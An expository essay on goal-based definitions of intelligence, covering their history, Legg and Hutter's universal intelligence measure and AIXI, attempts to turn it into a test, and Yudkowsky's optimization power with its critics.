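# Intelligence as the capacity to bring about futures that fit a goal: what the definition includes and leaves out for AI systems

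## The definition and its parts

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), and quite a few philosophers, define a system's intelligence as the extent to which it can, across many situations, bring about outcomes that fit a goal. This definition covers people, animals and machines, and much of the argument about the benefits and dangers of AI starts from it.

Goal-based definitions of intelligence apply to action in general the standard we use to compare drivers with different destinations. If one driver is bound for Lyon and another for Geneva, we look at whether each reaches their own destination and how each copes when a bridge is shut or fuel runs low. We don't mark down the first driver for failing to reach Geneva, and it makes no difference which city is nicer.

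Most later disputes come from four parts of the definition: the capacity implied by the word "can", the phrase "bring about", the goal, and the range of situations.

Capacity is what a system could bring about if someone set it to a goal, and exercise is what it does bring about. A driver asleep in a parked car, for example, still has the capacity to drive. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense while having no objective to apply its intelligence to, or no wish to use it. They set the case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is reasonable if the aim is a test, since a tester can always supply a goal. But a high score then shows only what a system does with the tester's goal, not what it will do when nobody has given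 it one.

A record of success is a poor guide to capacity if luck produced it. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Every "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes without hesitating, but this time, unknown to the player, a yes means being shot. A player not bright enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Intelligence is therefore a matter of expected success, which means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. Wealth can also bring success without intelligence. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* points out that a gift of ten billion dollars would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals, yet hardly anyone would say it had made the recipient more intelligent. The essay proposes dividing what someone achieves by the resources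 used, an idea it shares with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

"Bring about" means that a system must cause the outcome. A passenger who predicts to the minute when a car will reach Lyon may know the roads as well as the driver does, but only the driver causes the arrival. On a strict reading of the definition, the passenger's forecast counts as intelligence only if the forecast is itself the goal or somebody acts on it. The same applies to many successful AI systems, which predict outcomes without causing them.

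The definition requires a goal to measure a system against but doesn't specify where that goal comes from. In *What is an Intelligent System?*, Martin Molina (2026) describes a self-driving car that finds its way through the road network to a destination its passenger names. The car drives the same way whether we call the destination its goal or the passenger's. It is also hard to tell whether a system has a goal. The AI researcher Rich Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve one, according to *Rich Sutton*, Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton's essay.

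Range separates a good driver from someone who has memorized one road and is stuck when it closes. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people had reworked it. Everyone in this tradition wants some breadth, but they disagree about how much, and about how to combine results from different tasks. Molina notes that composite scores built from many AI benchmarks depend on a choice of tasks and weights on which there is no consensus. Legg and Hutter's own formula, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight.

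### Where the idea comes from

The idea is far older than computers. Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. The philosopher and psychologist William James turned it into a test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog swimming up for air searches until it finds a way down and under the rim. James summed up the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mind.

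James contributed a procedure, which is to block the usual path to a result and see whether the result still comes about. He also reported a case that is awkward for this test. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts with a purpose, but James declined to judge whether they were right. His test separates minds from mechanisms, though it may count too many things as minds, and it gives no way of ranking the things that pass.

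In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some machines have purposes in the full sense. Their example was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. It uses signals from the target to measure how far off course it is, and the size of the error controls its steering. Engineers call this negative feedback. A clock has no such purpose, because its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun has none either, because the aim belongs to whoever fires it. The paper thus separated a goal built into how a machine works from a goal that someone has in using it. It did this without assuming that the future causes the present, the assumption that had chiefly led scientists to give up talk of purpose.

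The paper grew out of an attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would work out where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it, as Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The resulting classification treats prediction as a refinement of purposeful behaviour, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Forecasting enters the tradition as an aid to steering, and none of the paper's categories fits a machine that only forecasts.

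Computer scientists made the test a matter of degree. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that we measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves "stated ends" despite the variations and difficulties of its task. They added that this is hard to see in narrow tasks, where a programmer can foresee everything that might happen. A few paragraphs later, when they explain "general intelligent action", the ends have become "the ends of the system". They do not remark on the change, but an end that a user states is different from one that the system has, and the arguments about danger depend on which is meant.

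John McCarthy, who helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth summer programme that officially began AI as a field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (*What is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). The word "computational" excludes muscle and money, which deals with the ten-billion-dollar gift more neatly than division does. But the definition leaves open which kinds of computation count as intelligent. McCarthy says nobody can yet specify these in general, so there is "not yet" a solid definition that does not refer to human intelligence. He thought intelligence came in kinds and degrees, so the question "is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer.

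Russell's definition has probably had the most influence on the debate about AI risk. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect our actions to achieve our objectives, and that AI researchers have defined machine intelligence the same way from the start. Perceiving, learning and inventing matter because they contribute to successful action. Russell argues that engineers should not aim for intelligence in this sense, because if people specify a machine's objectives badly, greater intelligence by this measure makes the machine worse to have. In an interview for the Ask A Biologist podcast episode *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark says he likes the broad definition of intelligence as "our ability to accomplish complex goals". This definition emphasizes the difficulty of the goal, while others emphasize range, so a superb chess program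 might score well on difficulty and badly on range.

In a companion paper, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual interacting with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and surroundings. Together, these features give their informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

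The definitions that Legg and Hutter list support theirs unevenly. Ten of the eighteen by AI researchers, including their own, explicitly mention goals or ends. None of the eighteen from dictionaries and other collective sources does; these refer instead to learning, understanding, acquiring knowledge and solving problems. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition already implies such abilities, since a system without them would fail in many environments, and that intelligence is the effect of these abilities, whatever they turn out to be. This is a fair reason to choose the more abstract definition, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries meant the same thing. A reader who thinks intelligence consists in understanding has no reason to accept that understanding is only a means of achieving goals.

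### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter's definition comes with a few technical terms that the rest of the field also uses. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The formal theory assumes nothing more about agents. A person pressing buttons is an agent, and so is a program that prints the digits of a square root regardless of what happens around it. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including whatever evaluates its performance. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from its past observations and actions.

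A reward is a number from the environment that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter took the idea from animal training, where a trainer can't explain the goal to a dog but can give it treats. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, and each environment determines what the agent must do to get it.

They illustrate this with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average and always guessing two earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and exactly one in 32 per cent, so two is the better guess. An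 agent that keeps count can discover the bias and switch. With fair coins, counting doesn't increase its winnings, so agents need to be tested in many environments because a test with only fair coins would not show that this agent is more capable than one that always guesses one.

A utility function scores possible outcomes by how much a system favours them. It applies whether or not the system receives any signal about the outcome, whereas a reward is a signal that arrives from outside. The driver bound for Lyon might give 1 to arriving by evening, 0.4 to arriving at midnight and 0 to not arriving. The motorway offers a 70 per cent chance of evening and a 30 per cent chance of midnight. The mountain road offers an 80 per cent chance of evening and a 20 per cent chance of not arriving. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 0.82 for the motorway and 0.80 for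 the mountain road, so the driver takes the motorway. If the driver gave midnight only 0.1, the motorway would drop to 0.73 and the driver would take the mountain road, even though the probabilities had not changed.

This sum is the expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as if it maximised expected utility. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In an essay for Edge, Russell described AI research as taking the utility function as given and working on maximising its expectation.

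### What a definition is for

Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition of intelligence is objectively correct, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. A goal-based definition is a stipulation, meaning that someone chose it for a purpose. Readers can still judge it by how clear it is, how well it fits the cases people already agree on, and what it helps people do.

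A field can make progress without precise definitions, up to a point. James thought that a young science does better with some vagueness. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar case with the example of self-driving cars. People have used the term loosely since the 1930s, and it was never obvious whether it covered a car guided by a buried cable, or one that crossed the United States in 1995 under its own control for 98.2 per cent of the trip. This vagueness did not hold back progress, but engineers had accident rates and unassisted mileage to go by in the meantime, and no one was deducing from the words "self-driving" what such cars would do once they became very good at it. People do make deductions of that kind from the word "intelligence", so vagueness does more harm there.

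The definition fits ordinary cases fairly well. It correctly counts Romeo as intelligent and the filings as not, and with some changes it can handle the lucky player and the rich one. Stephen Wolfram, at Wolfram Science, doubts that any general definition can succeed, and guesses that a workable one will always have to rely on particular details of human intelligence. Even if he is right, a definition that departs from everyday usage may be worth keeping because it is useful. MIRI argues that we usually care about performance, such as whether an AI could replace human workers or improve its own abilities, and a goal-based definition measures performance regardless of how the system produces it or whether it is conscious.

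*Playing Taboo with Intelligence* tells readers that its definition may not match their own and that this is no problem, because the essay has replaced the word with a description. That is right for the essay's own claims, but the difference matters when a conclusion about AI relies on another sense of the word. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an account of a public debate on whether the quest for true AI is an existential risk, reports that much of the discussion concerned what "intelligence" means. Mitchell, a computer scientist, held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean by incomplete instructions. On a goal-based definition, a machine could misread its instructions, pursue the misreading with great skill and still count as highly intelligent. Dropping the word would resolve part of that disagreement, but not the factual question of whether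 machines that become good at achieving goals also become good at understanding what people intended.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, more sharply dismisses the need for a definition. It argues that machines could harm us before anyone had defined intelligence, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. The harm doesn't depend on a definition, but the forecast of harm does, because it requires us to reason from the systems we can examine now to what more intelligent ones would do. An AI that outscores people on exams is evidence for that forecast only to the extent that exam scores and the ability to bring things about rise together.

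## Universal intelligence: reward averaged over all environments

Legg and Hutter's formula combines an agent's expected rewards from every environment into a single number, so it can be used to compare two systems that do well in different environments. Their informal definition gives no way of making that comparison.

### Building the formula

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. After two rounds, the history is o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂. Legg and Hutter write the agent as π, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history, and the environment as μ, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent doesn't know μ and has to infer what it can from the history.

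The first quantity to define, V, measures how well π does in μ. If we just add up the rewards, the result depends on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. With a discount of 5 per cent a round, however, an agent will plan only about 20 rounds ahead, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards count, and V is the expected total, a number between 0 and 1. V represents the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, and the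 goal is whatever the environment rewards.

The "wide range of environments" becomes the set E of all computable environments that respect this limit. E is infinite, so its members cannot all have the same weight. To decide which should count for more, Legg and Hutter consider a standard intelligence test question, in which the test-taker must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. People who answer 10 are following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence to reward this preference on average, which it will do if simpler environments have more weight.

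They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop will print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a very high one, because no program much shorter than the record itself would reproduce it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Putting the pieces together gives the universal intelligence of π, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

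Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment could have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex but very easy. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns how simple a hypothesis about the world is, not how hard it is to do well in that world.

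### Why Deep Blue scores below a very simple learner

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist earns all the available reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns half the available reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the 10-bit one.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
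|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.19** |

The generalist does only half as well as it could at the tasks it can do, but its score is still 192 times the specialist's.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue by the same reasoning. They compare it with a program that records its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten, this program takes the action that has brought the best reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess is complex enough to get little weight in the average, and Deep Blue would miss even trivial regularities elsewhere. The simple program therefore ranks higher, and learners with longer memories rank higher again. For example,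 if an environment gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, the simple program can't learn to alternate, but a version that also records its own recent actions can. An agent that plans two steps ahead does better still.

This ranking fits the intuition that Deep Blue is too inflexible to be generally intelligent. But it also shows how little weight the measure gives to rare and difficult skills. If the toy generalist acquired the specialist's perfect play, its score would rise by about half a per cent. An engineer could raise Deep Blue's score above the simple learner's by adding the simple learner to it, but chess would contribute almost nothing to the total.

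### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and starts by giving simpler hypotheses a higher probability, using the same 2^(−K) rule. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. To choose an action, it considers every possible future, averages the total reward over all the hypotheses, and picks the action with the highest average.

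AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it takes actions that are likely to reveal something useful because they raise the reward it expects later, and it stops exploring when little worth learning remains. No agent earns more reward on average under these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment through a lucky guess.

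Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's own equations. AIXI's top rank under Υ therefore shows that the theory is internally consistent, but it isn't independent evidence that either the agent or the measure captures intelligence.

AIXI also can't be run as a program, because no program can compute K. And because AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not computable, it can't represent a world that contains AIXI itself or another AIXI agent. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory handles both cases.

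### One scale for human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Legg, Hutter and others, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the score to place AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all the tasks and domains that people care about, which excludes systems that excel in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo. AIXI is the upper end of the continuum, which real systems can approach but never reach.

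Genewein and colleagues use a demanding standard for ASI, which they illustrate with a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. Most of their report is about how AI might get from AGI to ASI and what might slow this down. The possible routes include scaling up present methods, finding new ones, combining many agents, and having AI improve AI.

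They don't calculate a score for any system. The continuum supports the more modest claim that "more intelligent than people" has a meaning and that human ability is not an obvious stopping place. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning procedure that starts without data, so its proper counterpart is the model's design and training method. A fair comparison with a finished model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI's advantage is certain only when the set is broad enough.

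AGI and ASI are defined by human performance on tasks of human interest, but Υ, the scale they are placed on, gives most of its weight to very short programs, few of which would interest anyone. A system might go from human level to far beyond it in medicine and engineering with hardly any change in Υ. Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally, and that one could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". They add that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. It would also require someone to choose the tasks, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

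Nobody knows how people would score on universal intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

### No free lunch, and the choice of machine

Some critics have argued that no agent can be universally intelligent, citing the "no free lunch" theorems. In these, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that all optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. For each world in which 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8, there are others in which 58 or some other number follows, so a habit of continuing the pattern helps in some worlds and hurts in others.

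Legg and Hutter answer, correctly, that the no-free-lunch theorems assume equal weights, which Υ doesn't use. They allowed that a more general theorem of this kind might exist for computable agents, though they knew of none. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard adapted their measure to finite-state machines, which are simpler than the universal computers in the original, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. An earlier version of the paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), took the result as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

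The measure needs unequal weights, and these come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. Legg and Veness (2011) illustrate this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by comparing programming languages. A reference machine that resembles Lisp, a language built around lists, gives more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one that resembles Prolog, a language for logical rules, favours environments with a logical structure.

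Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines can add no more than the length of that program to K. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of only eight bits changes a weight by a factor of 256. Suppose that on another machine the specialist's environment takes 2 bits to describe and the generalist's two take 9 and 10. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.0015, so their order has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

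*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that there is essentially no limit to how badly AIXI can behave if its reference machine is poorly chosen. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On some reference machines, this environment has a very short program, so an AIXI using one of them initially assigns it a fairly high probability. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it can't find evidence against this environment, which looks exactly like the normal one until the agent departs from the policy. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior a "dogmatic prior".

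Their example is a task in which the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets one digit in three right, AIXI will stick to it and do worse than random guessing, which gets about half right. They use the same construction to show that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the measure's minimum on another, and that on a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Although Hutter had devised AIXI and co-written the measure, they conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

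One reasonable reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make only a minor difference for highly capable agents. But nobody has managed to define "natural". One attempt ranked machines by how easily other machines could imitate them, but the mathematics turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard.

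The measure can support a judgement such as "this agent is far more general than that one" if that judgement holds on every sensible reference machine people try. If two agents swap ranks when the reference machine changes, the theory doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

### Reward from outside

Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply the reward is a simplification. The universe does not reward particular agents, and the pain a person feels on touching something hot arises inside the person. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that determines the reward from the state of the world. They put this system in the environment partly for convenience and partly because an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum.

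Υ measures how much reward an agent's behaviour earns, regardless of what the agent is trying to do. It can therefore understate the ability of an agent that pursues its own goal. For example, a driver might be superb at reaching Lyon, whatever the roads are like, and have no interest in anything else. This driver earns nothing in environments that reward reaching Geneva, and Υ counts that as failure.

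The clearest case is an agent that tries to minimise its reward. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because swapping good and bad rewards turns a minimiser into a maximiser. A version of AIXI that minimises expected reward therefore gets the lowest score of any agent, even though it predicts and plans as well as AIXI does. A low Υ may only mean that the agent is pursuing something else, although a high Υ is good evidence of capacity.

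Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object more broadly that the definition assumes the goal, the values attached to outcomes and the boundary between agent and environment. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, with working out which problems there are to solve. They also argue that adding up goals can't remove this limit, because a "universal goal" that included every goal would be absurd. Any action that served some of its parts would damage others.

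Averaging over environments avoids part of this problem, since each environment has its own goal and the agent never has to pursue them all at once. It does not answer the complaint about where goals come from, though Legg and Hutter could fairly say that they never meant to explain that.

### Turning the definition into a test

No program can compute K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

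Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare the case to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could design a sequence with a pattern the tests miss, and we would have to call it random. This is a good defence of an incomputable definition, but it leaves open whether a computable test would even roughly approximate it.

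The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe found other obstacles when they tried to design such a test. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they calculated that roughly sixteen environments, those of 4 bits or fewer, would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. A tester who sampled environments by weight would keep drawing the same trivial ones, and a genius who was bad at simple things would score poorly. High complexity doesn't guarantee an interesting test either. An environment might reveal its complexity only after one exact sequence of n choices between two moves, which an agent moving at random has a one in 2ⁿ chance of finding.

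Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For example, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a Levin complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. This measure is computable, and under it a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had, and adjusted the difficulty to the agent taking the test. They called the result an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any point and still have an estimate, though longer tests give better ones.

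Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to be generated, so the sampling gives simpler environments more weight without requiring K to be calculated. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the others twice, once with the sign of each reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. The average reward over thousands of environments is the agent's "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient".

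In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness had expected. From lowest to highest, they were an agent that acted at random, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method called Q-learning, and a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, the AIXI approximation lost its advantage because it learned slowly. Small changes to the reference machine made no qualitative difference, which is encouraging, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they had tried only one basic machine. The agents were also all similar programs, written to act on rewards or at random, so the results give little evidence of how the measure would score a chess engine or a person.

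In a related experiment, a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tested both people and programs in a series of small interactive worlds with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the rewards in these worlds followed simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than humans. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reviewed results from a prototype of the anytime test and concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

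One could instead accept the result and conclude that people are less intelligent than we thought, but almost nobody does. This suggests that researchers are checking the formula against an idea of intelligence they already have, one tied to the world people live in. Legg and Veness considered building that world into the test by using a reference machine that makes environments with three-dimensional space and elementary physics likely. Scores on such a test would be more relevant to what a system could do outside the laboratory, but they would also depend on the test designers' judgement about which features of the world to include.

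## Optimization power: how small a target is hit

Yudkowsky's measure, optimization power, needs only one outcome and one set of preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good, by those preferences, as the one the system got. The rarer such results are, the smaller the target the system has hit.

To calculate optimization power in bits, we rank all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, find the share at least as good as the actual one, and take the base-two logarithm of one divided by that share. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system gets the third best. Three outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 3/1,024, or about one in 341, and the score is about 8.4 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits, the 512th would score 1 and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit means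 a target half the size. If the outcomes are not equally likely, we replace the share with the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have happened without the system.

Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport, even though he can't predict any of his friend's turns. If the trip has ten junctions with two exits each, and only one route gets there, a car that turned at random would arrive once in 1,024 trips on average, so arriving counts as 10 bits of optimization power.

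Universal intelligence averages an agent's rewards over every computable environment, whereas optimization power compares one result with the system's own preferences. An agent that tries to minimise its reward ranks last on universal intelligence but can score highly on optimization power. The preferences have to be established separately, however, because any sequence of thirty coin tosses scores 30 bits if we decide afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence.

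A single result is also little evidence of what the system would do elsewhere, and the score doesn't separate luck from skill. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16 million scores about 24 bits. Legg and Hutter avoid rewarding luck by using expected reward. For cases where we know the likely consequences of each plan, Yudkowsky similarly suggests asking how few of the possible plans have an expected utility as high as the chosen one. Buying a lottery ticket would usually score badly on that measure, even if the ticket won.

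### From power to intelligence

The essay ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Yudkowsky explains the two conditions this adds to optimization, efficiency and range, with examples of things that have large effects but lack something we expect of intelligence.

A large asteroid could do enormous damage, but if people push it off course, it will not correct its path, and nothing will send another in its place. Yudkowsky concludes that it doesn't steer the future in any meaningful sense. A tiger does steer, because it follows prey that dodges and waits below prey that climbs a tree. But someone who comes back with a tank or poisoned meat will defeat it, because tigers did not evolve to deal with either.

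Evolution has a very wide range. It can exploit any chain of causes that affects reproduction, and it produced both the bee and the beaver, each of which can build only its own kind of structure. But it has to test each variation on real organisms. Yudkowsky says in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that human engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs. An engineer can rule out a whole class of designs by reasoning about what they have in common, without building any.

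The formula alone doesn't exclude the asteroid. Very few paths through the solar system end at Earth, so an asteroid that preferred to hit Earth would score many bits for doing so. Yudkowsky excludes it with a separate rule that we should attribute preferences to something only if no simpler description predicts its behavior equally well. Gravity is enough to predict the asteroid's path, just as we can predict a coin that always lands heads without attributing a desire for heads to it.

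### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so it was unclear how intelligence differed from them. Another reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that engineers designed. This explains where the buyer's results come from, but the measure still counts those results toward the buyer's optimization power, so an idiot king has more of it than a brilliant peasant, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observes.

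Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide optimization power by the resources used. This works badly as a formula because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A program that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best needs about a thousand attempts to reach 10 bits and about a million to reach 20. Its bits per attempt fall by a factor of about 500, so it looks 500 times less intelligent because someone let it run for longer. The same problem arises with the ten-billion-dollar gift that *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* uses to argue for division. Unless the recipient's bits rise in proportion to their spending, division gives them a lower intelligence score than they had before the gift.

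Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably better designed. He instead compares minds that have the same resources, which may leave some pairs unranked. Comparing at equal resources deals with the gift, since we can give two people the same budget and see who does more with it.

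Hanson had proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky replied that this requires a way to compare unlike inputs, such as memory and processing speed. Economists would use market prices, but prices depend on the judgement of the people who set them, so we can't use them to measure how intelligent a whole economy is.

Legg and Hutter would leave resource limits out of the definition of intelligence, calling them either superfluous or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real system's performance already reflects them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much of it. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. We would not call it more intelligent than us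 just because its brain is much smaller. They accept that even a gigantic table of precomputed answers, however wasteful, would count as highly intelligent if it worked well across enough environments.

The rat is a good argument against dividing by resources, but it doesn't settle what to say about evolution. Universal intelligence partly answers this because it already penalises one kind of waste. An agent that needs a million rounds to learn something usually loses the reward it could have earned in those rounds, so agents that learn from little data score higher. Evolution's waste is largely of this kind, because it learns only from what happens to living organisms. The remaining disagreement is about computation and brain size, and there Legg and Hutter seem right to treat efficiency as a separate virtue. An engineer choosing between two equally capable systems will want the more efficient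 one, but doesn't need to call it more intelligent.

### What the bits count

Armstrong (2012) objects in *How to measure optimisation power* that optimization power measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits beyond the best human one that was only slightly better, and nobody would need to fear that AI. One reader replied that this depends on the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is correct, but it means we can't infer the size of a system's effects from its score in bits.

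More bits of optimization power don't necessarily mean a harder task. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two tasks in a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do this. In the second, the ten million digits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the program is much harder to write.

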